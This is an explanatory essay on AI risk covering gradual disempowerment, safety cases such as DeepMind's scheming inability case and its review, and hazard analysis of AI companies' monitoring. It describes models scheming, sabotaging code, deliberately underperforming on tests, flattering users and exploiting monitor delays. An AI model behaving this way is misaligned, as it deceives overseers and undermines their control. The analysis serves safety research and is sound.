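One objection is that people own the AI systems. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that if AI systems earn no wages, all the income they produce goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they did earn wages, competition would probably keep their pay low, because it would be cheap to make more of them, and governments could tax those wages. Competition also doesn't require companies to let AI own anything. An owner can tell an agent to make as much money as possible without ever checking in, and still keep the money.

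This is a strong reply to the claim that humanity as a whole would become poor. It is much less reassuring for people who live on wages and own no shares, and according to the same notes, wealth is likely to become far more concentrated.

Ownership also has to survive for a long time in a changing society. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's argument that the English landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting with most of the advantages. When Kulveit announced the paper on a forum, Matthew Barnett used the same example to argue the opposite. He wrote that groups often lose relative power as an economy grows, and that few people think the aristocracy's decline was bad.

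Both uses of the example are fair, but the aristocrats lost power to a much larger group of people, which gave more of the population a say. In the future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, fewer people would have a say, or none would. The aristocrats' experience is therefore better evidence that wealth doesn't guarantee influence than that people should welcome losing influence.

Voters could demand a share of the profits to make up for what workers lose. They would be most likely to succeed while the economy still needs their labor, since threatening to strike gives them little leverage once machines can do the work.

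### Would aligned systems warn people in time?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that an aligned system would warn its principal if it could see that a policy would take away all their influence. The objection concerns the most powerful people, the few dozen who run the leading AI companies and the governments of the leading countries. With truthful and very capable assistants, they would know what was coming, and they should be able to reach an agreement because they are few and deal with each other repeatedly. The notes add that a gradual process gives people time to study the problem and respond as it unfolds, with AI's help.

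David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, said in an interview with Rob Wiblin that even an AI perfectly aligned with its user wouldn't stop ordinary competition from driving everybody towards a bad outcome. For example, a shopkeeper whose assistant explains the danger still has to match the prices of the automated shop across the road. Her assistant can help her campaign for a new law, but people who profit from the old one can use their own assistants to oppose the change.

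A system may also be unable to give a reliable warning. Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, argues that predicting the effects of large policies is fundamentally hard for machines as well as people, because the possibilities multiply and some of the uncertainty can't be removed. Organisations turn to AI for these questions because their own staff find them difficult, and that difficulty also makes it hard for them to notice when the answers are wrong. If nothing seems to go wrong, they trust the system more, check it less and use it for more decisions, and other organisations copy them.

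Pilditch wrote about language models before the large improvements of the past two years, and says AI might well come to reason better than people about such questions. Even then, a minister would struggle to tell a good twenty-year forecast from a bad one. Warnings are more likely to help when the harm comes soon enough for people to see that earlier warnings were right.

### Is change slow enough for institutions to adapt?

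Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that events will move as fast as many of these stories assume. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its largest economic and social effects to take decades. They distinguish three steps, each with its own speed limit: inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people to adopt the products and change how they work. A hospital may take only a month to buy a system that can read scans, but need years to change its staffing, its legal responsibilities and the way its departments work together.

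Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world in which people and organisations remain in control, and controlling AI becomes a growing part of people's jobs. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable, and they present their view as the median outcome, not a certainty.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated part of this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, after another year and a half of rapid progress. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think that human and organisational change will set the pace. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, while clinical trials still take years. They also report that expert reviewers rejected research papers produced by leading AI agents, and see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and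 on open-ended ones. If that gap lasts, companies will need people's judgement for longer than the job-replacement argument assumes.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, describes a process that requires no sudden advance in AI, so slow change doesn't refute it, but does give people more time to respond. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the paper for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The paper traces how each loss of influence leads to further losses, but says little about people who might see what is happening and resist, for example by striking or electing governments that restrict AI.

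Jedlička allows that resistance could be disorderly, because people act on what they expect. For example, customers who fear that a bank will fail may rush to withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Fear of what AI might do could likewise cause serious conflict before AI does it. This makes people less likely to lose power gradually and quietly, but the conflict could itself do great harm.

Competition could also shorten the delays that Kapoor and colleagues describe. Some of these delays give people a say. A clinical trial slows down a new drug, for example, but lets doctors and patients find out whether it is safe. Kapoor and colleagues do object to some delays. They criticise resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, and would like faster drug testing. They want serious reform of institutions and more effort to help society withstand harm.

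That seems sensible, but many sensible reforms could together remove most of the points where a person can say no. A country that automates its courts, planning system and benefits office to speed them up may improve each one and still leave its citizens with nobody to argue with. To avoid this, reformers would have to work out which delays protect people before removing any.

### Does the argument secretly assume misalignment?

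Whether society is harmed depends on whom the AI systems are aligned with and who loses influence. Suppose every AI system serves a particular person. Factory owners have systems that run their factories, and ministers have systems that run their departments. If these people no longer need workers, taxpayers or soldiers, most of the population could lose its influence even though every system is perfectly aligned with someone. This requires no hidden misalignment, and it requires no coup because the owners and ministers may simply not intervene.

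It is harder to explain how the owners and ministers would lose control too. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* concludes that the most convincing versions of the argument either rely on misalignment or end with power in a few people's hands. Its author can imagine everybody losing influence even if alignment is solved, but guesses that this is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. Critch is far more worried, and in a 2024 estimate quoted by Kulveit and colleagues gave a 50 per cent chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that ends in extinction. These are personal judgements, and their wide disagreement shows how little evidence there is to settle the matter.

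A principal can also be an organisation, which makes the loss of all human control easier to imagine. Suppose a company's AI systems serve its growth, and shareholders, whose own systems advise them to maximise returns, vote out any director who puts something else first. Every system is aligned with its principal, but no person controls the company. Critics reply that shareholders are people, and would change the company's goals before they let it ruin them. Whether they could depends on how much control directors and shareholders have over large companies, which people disagreed about long before AI.

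*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also describes a version of the case that its author considers stronger, in which AI systems are slightly misaligned but don't seek power. They flatter their users, play down distant risks and spend some resources on pointless projects of their own. People who accept this behavior get ahead of those who don't, and come to believe it is harmless. They hear warnings from more truthful systems as insults. The author doubts that this state would last, because people would also set millions of capable systems to work on improving alignment. If that work succeeded, the flattery and waste would end, but workers who were no longer needed would still depend on the goodwill of the systems' owners.

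## What do safety cases for AI systems cover, and what do they leave out?

The company that builds an AI system usually decides whether it is safe enough to release. AI companies have begun to set out their reasons in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated context. Safety cases could in principle cover teams of agents, markets and institutions, but so far AI companies' safety cases have mostly covered people who misuse a model and models that pursue the wrong goals.

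### An idea from the nuclear industry

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry, which formally introduced them in 1965. Companies in dangerous industries had usually shown that a product was safe by following design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on this approach, because the rules didn't encourage companies to examine everything that might go wrong.

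Reviewers of a safety case assume that the system is unsafe until the developer gives them convincing reasons to think otherwise, but the developer can choose whatever methods suit the system. The practice has spread to aviation, defence and self-driving cars. Most practitioners consider it effective, though Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little hard evidence that it works and that such evidence is difficult to produce. Critics say safety cases often give false assurance because good ones are so hard to write and review. Safety engineers call a case that merely rubber-stamps a decision "paper safety".

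### The parts of a case

Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent to reorder its medicines. The *top claim* might be that the agent will leave a ward without an essential drug no more than once in ten years. The *system boundary* determines whether this claim covers the AI model alone or also the stock records and the ordering software. The *context* is one hospital with a fixed list of suppliers and a pharmacist who checks the orders every morning.

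The developer then divides the top claim into *sub-claims*: the agent notices when a drug is running low, it orders the right amount, and the pharmacist catches most of its errors. Each sub-claim needs *evidence*, such as test results or past records. A *defeater* is something that, if true, would undermine a sub-claim or its evidence. For example, the pharmacist may have stopped reading the orders after a month without mistakes. The developer has to answer each defeater, or admit the remaining risk and explain why it is acceptable.

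If the top claim depends on every sub-claim, doubts about them add up. Let d₁ be the chance that the first sub-claim is false, d₂ the chance that the second is, and so on. Then

chance that at least one sub-claim is false ≤ d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ.

If a safety case rests on three sub-claims, each with a 2 per cent chance of being false, its argument has up to a 6 per cent chance of failing. If it failed, the hospital might still avoid running out of a drug by luck, but the safety case would no longer give it a reason to expect that.

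In older industries, engineers start a safety case when they start the design, and keep it up to date until they retire the system. Feakins and colleagues criticise AI researchers for concentrating on release. They point out that the safety of aircraft engines depends on careful decisions throughout their development, as well as on flight tests.

### Too weak to cause a catastrophe

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for an imaginary AI model that anyone with a free account can use online. The top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable risk, which they define as a yearly chance of at least one in ten million of causing an event that kills at least a thousand people. The context includes an AI assistant that monitors use of the model and reports suspected abuse to the company's staff.

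An *inability argument* holds that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried. The developer lists the ways a model might cause one and asks experts what abilities each would require. These abilities become red lines. The developer then tests the model to show that it doesn't cross any of them, and has outsiders attack it to look for abilities the developer's tests missed. Because users will find better ways to prompt the model and connect it to tools, the developer also leaves a margin for a year of these improvements and some further training. Once improvements have used up the margin, the developer has to write a new safety case.

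A developer couldn't show that a risk is below one in ten million per year by releasing the model and waiting. If an event hasn't happened in T years, an observer can be 95 per cent confident only that its rate is below about 3/T per year, so T would have to be about 30 million years. The safety case therefore depends on a judgement that a model which fails certain tests couldn't cause a catastrophe by some other route. Buhl and colleagues don't claim that their sketch would be good enough, even for the models of 2024.

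Inability arguments also stop working as models improve. The developer then has to argue that its safeguards will hold, or that the model won't use its dangerous abilities to cause a catastrophe.

### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published an inability argument about *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer didn't intend. It argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model was almost certainly incapable of doing severe harm in this way when used inside the company. This avoids the harder problem of proving that the model is aligned. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, describe the argument, which has two premises:

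1. To do severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and *situational awareness*, meaning a grasp of what it is and where it is running.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. To support the first, DeepMind considered how a scheming model might sabotage code, research or decisions. It also compared the model to its employees. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled of them from sabotaging or taking over the company, so DeepMind inferred that a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to succeed. To support the second, it tested the model on tasks that require stealth or situational awareness.

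The second premise seems robust because it holds if the model lacks either ability, though this helps less if models that have one ability tend to have the other. A model that is better at planning is likely to be better at both, and one that deliberately did badly on the tests for one ability might do the same on the tests for the other.

### Six reviewers, three months

The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on DeepMind's case for three months. They had little contact with the company and worked mainly from its published material. To counter people's bias towards their own arguments, they set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. They praised DeepMind for stating its argument unusually clearly, releasing its tests and listing some reasons the argument might fail, but they found large gaps.

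The top claim in DeepMind's safety case was much broader than the argument for it. The diagram says the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", which seems to include accidents and harm by malicious users, but the accompanying text is mostly about scheming. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind meant to cover mistakes or cases where a person and a scheming model work together.

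The reviewers also could not tell what system the claim was about. DeepMind had tested the language model, but a deployed model also has memory, tools and software that breaks jobs into steps, and monitors and people watch what it does. The reviewers listed eleven such components, and DeepMind's tests examined only one. The others could undermine the argument. A memory of earlier jobs might give the model knowledge of its surroundings that it lacked in the tests. The surrounding software might also combine harmless-looking actions into a harmful sequence that no monitor notices, even if the model isn't very stealthy.

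The environment was just as unclear. "Internal deployment" could mean use within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail. An error in software on billions of phones requires very different safeguards from an error in a research group's experiment.

DeepMind expected the safety case to hold for the model's immediate successors over about four months, but didn't tie this period to anything measurable. Meanwhile, its engineers were trying to make models better at planning and at understanding their situation. Customers want these abilities, which are among those that could undermine the case.

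Finally, the case didn't define severe harm. Shah and colleagues, writing for DeepMind a month earlier, had described it as harm "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers needed a definition, so they defined it as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

Barrett and colleagues also judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model didn't reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. They add that behavioural tests alone can't give the level of assurance that such a high-stakes decision needs.

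Some of this criticism may hold DeepMind to a standard it wasn't trying to meet. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on a release or meant it as research, and they judged it as if a release depended on it. They also say the gaps reflect the state of the whole field.

### Severe harm without a scheme

The reviewers looked for routes to severe harm that don't require scheming. One is over-reliance inside the AI company, where staff check a model's work less and less until it writes most of the software and nobody understands the code well enough to notice problems. The reviewers consider this highly plausible unless a company has strong oversight, and it could happen with a fully aligned model. Showing that the model lacks stealth doesn't rule out this risk, because the model isn't hiding anything.

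Ordinary unreliability could also be enough to cause great harm. On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. One estimate put the losses in Britain alone at $2 billion or more. In both cases, a single bad change passed the usual checks and reached a system that could do enormous damage.

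Barrett and colleagues cite these failures to dispute DeepMind's premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. CrowdStrike is the better example, since Knight Capital lost less than half the $1 billion threshold in Barrett and colleagues' own definition. DeepMind could reply that neither failure significantly harmed humanity, and that both were accidents, while its safety case was about scheming. But if one careless change can do so much damage, a scheming model might need to get only one change past its reviewers, and catching it the next day would be too late to prevent the damage.

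### Why DeepMind concentrates on misuse and misalignment

DeepMind has explained why its strategy leaves out accidents and structural risks. Shah and colleagues argue that testing and other standard engineering practices have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and they expect these practices to work about as well for AI. They concede that such harm is rare partly because they set the bar for "severe" so high. To reduce it further, they suggest making models more capable, keeping them out of situations with extreme stakes, checking their actions automatically and releasing them in stages. Staged releases address failures like CrowdStrike's, because an update sent first to a few thousand computers can't crash millions at once.

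Shah and colleagues leave out structural risks because addressing them often requires norms and institutions that a developer can't create. They add that their technical work could still help. If developers learn to align models with any target they choose, governments could require a particular target by law, even one that is hard to define precisely.

These are sensible reasons for dividing up the work, but the remaining risks may go unaddressed. DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for severe risks, covers misuse, misalignment and the use of models to speed up AI research. Barrett and colleagues note that it doesn't cover mistakes, structural risks or combinations such as a criminal using a misaligned model.

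A company's framework also sets the limits of its safety cases. According to Buhl and colleagues, a framework applies to all of a company's most advanced models, while a safety case applies to one system and can draw on the framework's thresholds. They want each case to justify the thresholds it uses. Otherwise, a developer could prove that it had followed its own policy without showing that the policy keeps people safe.

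### What OpenAI now includes

OpenAI has widened its safeguards, mainly because of its own incidents. Its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, explains how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. It covers OpenAI's released models and, in some cases, models used inside the company that might get around oversight. By August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

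In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers have structured safety documents before continuing any large run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and investigations of misaligned behaviour.

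OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the protections in more detail. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and a second one before public release. The table is based on the summary in a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
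|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and tests in isolation | Isolation, monitoring |
| Internal use | Staff use it for real work | Alignment, filters for dangerous activity, monitoring |
| Public release | Anyone OpenAI supplies | Alignment, filters, later investigation |

This boundary is much wider than the one around DeepMind's tests. It includes the model's tools and network connections, the monitors, the people who respond to an alarm, and any groups of agents that OpenAI runs. One reason OpenAI gives for strict isolation during research is that its researchers use larger multi-agent setups than the public does. In one, 10,000 agents worked together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a mathematical question about how fluids move.

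After a model's release, OpenAI's investigators look for users involved in cyberattacks, biological weapons, illicit copying of models, or incidents in which a model misbehaved. They can combine information from several accounts, which helps them find someone who has split a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces. Combining information would help less in a market where thousands of honest users' agents keep prices high.

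### Who could argue for the rest?

Developers could cover some of the remaining risks by widening the scope of their safety cases. Agents that are safe individually may be unsafe together, so a developer can test teams of its agents as well as single ones. It can also give a thousand copies of its model the same information and see whether they all try to use the same server. To find out whether its own staff rely too much on AI, it can plant errors in AI-written code and count how many the reviewers catch. These tests take work, but the developer already has the systems and access they require.

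Other risks depend on facts that only the deployer, the organisation using the system, is likely to know. The makers of ShotSpotter could test how accurately their microphones detect gunfire, but the Chicago police knew how many officers were free to respond and which other calls would have to wait. Similarly, a hospital knows how long a nurse has to check an agent's advice.

A case for such a system could have two parts. The developer might argue that its agent is safe for deciding which patients to send home, provided that a nurse reviews every decision within an hour. The hospital would then use its staff rotas and records to show that this happens. But a developer could protect itself by writing conditions that no busy hospital can meet. The case would then look complete, and the hospital would get the blame when something went wrong.

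This arrangement also fails for structural risks in the strict sense, where by definition changing one system would not have prevented the harm. Every developer might be able to show that the world would be no safer without its product, so every safety case could pass and the harm would still happen. In the example of the two nuclear powers whose AI systems track each other's submarines, neither government could make the argument without knowing what the other's system can do, and neither could promise that the other won't improve its system. People may also disagree about what counts as harm, such as whether a price that a shopkeeper considers healthy is the result of a conspiracy against customers.

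A smaller problem of the same kind affects risks that each developer does control. If a thousand systems each had a chance of just under one in ten million per year of causing a catastrophe, all would pass the test in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, but together they could carry a risk of nearly one in ten thousand per year. A threshold for each system limits the total risk only if somebody also limits the number of systems.

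### A safety case for Saturday night

In the earlier example of a town where AI agents book restaurant tables, the restaurants might want assurance that late cancellations by agents will leave no more than one table in twenty empty on a fully booked Saturday. This should be one of the easier claims to support about a large group of agents, because the harm is modest, easy to count and happens every week. The table shows what an argument for this claim would need.

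| Sub-claim | Evidence | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Few agents hold a second table | Tests of every agent in use, including with users who insist on two | Each developer, for its own agent |
| Agents don't crowd onto the same restaurants and then cancel together | Joint tests of different companies' agents | Nobody, unless the developers cooperate |
| Restaurants can refill some cancelled tables | Booking records | Each restaurant, for its own tables |
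| The mix of agents won't change much | Numbers of users and notice of updates | Each developer, which may not want rivals to know |

Suppose the town has 400 tables and no restaurant manages to refill a cancelled one. The claim then allows 20 empty tables. The town reaches that limit if 380 parties book all 400 tables, with 20 of the parties holding two each. A developer whose agent serves 300 of those parties could prove that its agent never holds two tables for the same party, but the town would still reach the limit if 20 of the other 80 parties double-booked.

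The number of double bookings may also grow. An agent that holds two tables gives its user more choice, so other users may ask for the same service or switch to the agent that offers it. The claim could therefore become false within months, even if the largest developer changed nothing. A good safety case would name a warning sign that the claim no longer holds, such as a rise in late cancellations, but someone would have to collect the figures from all the restaurants.

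Joint tests would help only if they resembled a real Saturday's bookings. In the server experiment, showing agents how many requests each server had received made them crowd together more, and a booking website that displays how busy each restaurant is might have the same effect. A company that supplied nearly every agent in town could test almost the whole group by itself, but a single faulty update could then affect every restaurant on the same night.

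The claim in this example can at least be measured. A claim that people will keep the power to overrule their institutions would be far harder to test, because there is no agreed way to measure that power or to decide how much of it is enough.

### Is it better to prove something small?

Developers can defend narrow safety cases by pointing out that people can check them. Engineers can estimate the risk from a reactor because they can specify in advance most of the ways it might fail. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that this approach doesn't work for general-purpose AI, which operates in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error. Laws in California and the European Union call for assessments of large-scale risks but mostly leave the methods undefined. Jackson and colleagues limit their own study to catastrophic misuse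 and some forms of loss of control.

A safety case that tried to cover every harm would need many sub-claims, some with hardly any evidence. If there were 50 sub-claims and each had a 1 per cent chance of being false, the chance that at least one was false could be as high as 50 per cent. Reviewers might also approve such a long document because they couldn't follow it, in which case their approval would be little evidence of safety.

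DeepMind's case partly supports this defence. It was narrow enough for six outsiders working part-time to find its weak steps and explain exactly what was wrong with them. But its most important step, the inference that a system that fails certain tests will be harmless in real use, was still among the hardest to check.

Some broad claims are easier to check than whether one model is stealthy. For example, researchers can learn much about whether nine agents working together write safe hospital software by running the team many times and counting the patients its programs miss. A claim suits a safety case if somebody could discover, at a reasonable cost and before much harm is done, that it is false. Developers could therefore add such claims one at a time, and tests of teams seem a good place to start. A safety case is probably the wrong tool for harms that build up over decades among many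 companies and governments.

A narrow safety argument is most harmful when it is presented with a broad headline claim. A minister who read that Gemini 2.5 Pro "could not cause severe harm" might stop worrying about accidents, which DeepMind's argument hardly addressed. DeepMind could have limited its claim to say that the model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, in specified uses inside the company, over the next four months. The minister would then have known to ask who was examining what the claim left out.

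## What do sociotechnical analyses add, and what do they miss?

A *sociotechnical analysis* usually begins with a search for ways a system could do harm, whereas a developer writes a safety case to show that a system is safe. The analyst treats the technology, its users and the institutions around it as one system, and can therefore find dangers that arise even when every part works as intended. Much of the approach comes from the engineer Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of safety methods for aircraft, spacecraft and other systems that depend on software.

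### Accidents in which nothing broke

An accident doesn't require a broken part. Leveson and Thomas (2018) show this in *STPA Handbook* with cases like that of a car rental company in Washington State, which fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the crossing set off the devices, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. A costlier example is the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to switch off the engines on landing. Sensors in the legs were meant to detect the landing, but they also gave a false signal when the legs unfolded. This was normal for the sensors, but the software's requirements didn't mention it, so the software took the signal for a landing and switched off the engines 40 metres above the ground.

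Leveson therefore regards safety as an *emergent property*, meaning it depends on how the parts of a system interact. The anti-theft devices were perfectly reliable and still caused the trouble. An unreliable part can also be harmless if something else catches its failures. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies this idea to software that predicts where crimes will happen. Developers can try to remove bias from the predictions, but if police already patrol some neighbourhoods too heavily, officers will still make more arrests there. Those arrests can then become training data for the next version.

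### Can a model be safe by itself?

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can judge whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. Their main example is phishing. A phishing email is usually malicious because of the web page or attachment it leads to, which the model writing the email has no access to. The best defences are therefore outside the model, such as software that scans incoming mail and blocks known malicious addresses. One exception is content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as images of child sexual abuse. Narayanan and Kapoor also say their argument is weaker for accidents than for misuse.

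A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects to blanket statements of this kind. It argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the wider system or the deployment context, and that it takes skill to work out which.

The disagreement is partly about words. A glass is fragile even in a cupboard, because it would break in many ordinary situations. Similarly, a model can be unsafe by itself if it would do harm in most of the settings where people are likely to use it. A model that secretly sabotaged any code it worked on would be an example. A model can also be safe by itself if it is too weak to do much damage anywhere, which is the idea behind inability arguments. Other models are harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. Goal alignment removes much of what could make a model unsafe everywhere, so the remaining dangers depend more on the setting.

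*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses *upstream* for work on a model's general behaviour, such as whether it will explain how to make a bomb. *Downstream* work concerns a system in a particular setting, such as a self-driving car on certain roads in certain weather. Upstream tests save effort because a developer can run them once for thousands of customers, but they can't reveal a hazard that comes from one customer's procedures.

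### The four steps of STPA

Leveson's method for finding such hazards is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. It treats safety as a matter of control. A *controller*, which can be a person, a program or an organisation, gives instructions and receives feedback about the results. Air traffic controllers, for example, tell pilots where to fly and monitor where they go. Accidents can happen when the instructions, the feedback or the controller's beliefs don't fit the situation. Analysts look for these accidents in four steps:

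1. They choose the *losses* they want to prevent, meaning anything that people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. They then list the *hazards*, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions. A release of radioactive material from a power station is a hazard. The wind that blows it towards a city is not, because engineers can't control the wind.
2. They draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who instructs whom and what feedback comes back.
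3. They go through the instructions in the diagram and look for situations in which each would lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas call these *unsafe control actions*.
4. They write *causal scenarios*, which explain why a controller might take an unsafe action, or why a safe action might not have the intended effect.

### A pharmacy agent that makes no mistakes

Suppose a pharmacy uses an AI agent to approve repeat prescriptions. Some patients take an arthritis medicine that can damage the liver, so they have a blood test every three months. The agent perfectly follows the pharmacy's instructions to approve a request if the doctor's authorisation is still valid, the patient's tablets have nearly run out, and the latest blood result on record is normal.

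The losses to prevent are harm from the medicine and harm from going without it. One hazard is that a patient receives more tablets after a blood test shows the medicine is unsafe for them. Another is that a patient runs out of tablets they still need. Liver failure may also depend on how much the patient drinks, which the pharmacy can't control.

In the control structure, the doctor authorises or cancels a patient's repeat prescriptions, the agent approves each request, and the pharmacy's staff send out the tablets. The laboratory provides feedback by putting blood results on the patient's record. Just drawing the diagram reveals a gap in the feedback, because nobody tells the doctor when tablets have left the pharmacy.

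Leveson and Thomas list four ways an action can be unsafe and say that these provably cover every case. The table applies them to the pharmacy.

| Problem | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not acting | The agent rejects a request from a patient whose result is normal | Patient runs out |
| Acting | The agent approves a request although the latest result is abnormal | Unsafe tablets |
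| Acting too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent approves a request after a blood test but before the result arrives | Unsafe tablets |
| Stopping too soon or continuing too long | The doctor's authorisation stays in force for days after an abnormal result | Unsafe tablets |

Tests of the agent would show that it never wrongly rejects a request and never approves one despite an abnormal result, but they wouldn't reveal that it approves requests too early, because its answer is always correct for the record it is given.

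A causal scenario shows how the early approval happens. Before the pharmacy used the agent, a pharmacist took three days to reach each request. The laboratory takes two days to report a result, so the result always arrived first. The delay protected patients, although nobody had planned it as a safeguard. The agent approves requests within a minute. A patient who has a blood test on Monday morning and asks for tablets the same day now gets a month's supply on Tuesday. On Wednesday an abnormal result arrives and the doctor cancels the prescription, believing this will stop the medicine, as it always has.

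If 400 patients take the medicine, they have 1,600 blood tests a year. If 1 per cent of the results are abnormal and half the patients ask for tablets on the day of their test, about eight patients a year will receive a month's supply of tablets they shouldn't take. Testers could replay thousands of old requests without discovering this, because they would give the agent the records the pharmacist saw, which already included the results.

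If a test result is outstanding, the pharmacy could have the agent approve a few days' supply until it arrives. That would be better than making the agent wait, since a patient who asked on their last day of tablets would run out. The laboratory would also have to record when it takes a sample, or the agent wouldn't know that a result was outstanding. Caring more about patients wouldn't give the agent this information, although a more inquisitive agent might ask patients about recent tests. The harm isn't structural by Shah and colleagues' test, since one new safeguard would prevent it, but it is difficult to find out that the safeguard is necessary.

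### STPA inside an AI company

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that STPA can identify causes of harm that less structured analysis may miss. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to an imaginary AI company whose engineers use a coding agent. They based the company on real companies' public documents and assumed it had ordinary safeguards, such as automated monitoring and human review of the agent's code. They then examined how people could still lose the ability to check, undo or stop the agent's changes in time.

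Carlucci and colleagues examined the companies' published safety rules using STECA, a method for analysing early plans. The rules named nobody responsible for four important tasks: keeping access policies up to date, assessing catastrophic risks, pausing or restricting a model, and reporting incidents. They named someone who could widen a model's use early, but nobody who could narrow it again. Companies may have assigned these jobs privately. But California law requires assessments of catastrophic risk, so Carlucci and colleagues argue that outsiders should be able to check who carries them out.

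Researchers using STPA found several ways that a correct decision could come too late. For example, the safety team may shut down an agent only after it has done the damage, because an alarm waited in a queue or the decision needed approval. The documents describe monitoring that can run 30 minutes behind the agent, so an agent that makes one change a minute could make 30 changes in that time.

The third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), is for finding out how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause harm. Carlucci and colleagues describe four patterns that require neither a broken safeguard nor a scheming model:

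- Safeguards weaken together. Managers grant exceptions and remove alarms that never catch anything, while the amount of code grows faster than the number of reviewers. Each decision seems sensible, but they all respond to the same pressure to save time.
- The company switches to a new model overnight, while its monitors are still set up for the old one.
- The agent's code and tests gradually fill the company's software, and become the standard by which people judge its later work.
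- Reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code, so they check whether the code does what the agent says and not whether it should do something else.

Safeguards can weaken without anybody deciding to check less. If ten reviewers each work six hours a day and together review 240 code changes written by AI agents, they have 15 minutes for each change. If the agents start producing four times as many changes, the reviewers have less than four minutes for each, but the company can still truthfully say that a person reviews all its code.

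These patterns are hypothetical, because Carlucci and colleagues worked from descriptions of how companies are supposed to operate, whereas FRAM is meant for studying how people actually work. The researchers also discarded two patterns, one because the safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it was an ordinary software problem. That makes the remaining four more credible, but only a company's own records could show whether they occur.

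### Three layers of evaluation

STPA can identify hazards, but someone still has to measure how often they cause harm. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023) proposes evaluating AI systems at three layers. *Capability* evaluations examine a system's outputs and components. *Human interaction* evaluations examine what happens to the people who use it. *Systemic impact* evaluations examine its effects on society, the economy and the natural environment.

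They use misinformation as an example. A capability test can show how often a model states something false. Whether anybody believes it depends on who is reading and whether the application labels the text as AI-generated, so researchers have to study users. Whether false statements damage public knowledge depends partly on whether a country has institutions that people trust to check facts.

At the pharmacy, a capability test would show that the agent follows its instructions. A study of human interaction might find that doctors check patients' records less often once the agent is in use. Systemic effects could appear if every pharmacy in the country used the same agent. For example, the agents might all approve requests just after midnight and send a month's orders to one wholesaler within the same hour.

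Weidinger and colleagues collected the evaluations of generative AI they knew of as of 10 October 2023. Most were at the capability layer, and few covered human interaction or systemic impact. Coverage within the capability layer was also uneven. Three quarters of all the evaluations tested only text, four tested audio and none tested video. The collection included 83 evaluations of stereotyping and similar harms, but 60 of those tested only text, and about one in six dealt with bias about gender and occupation.

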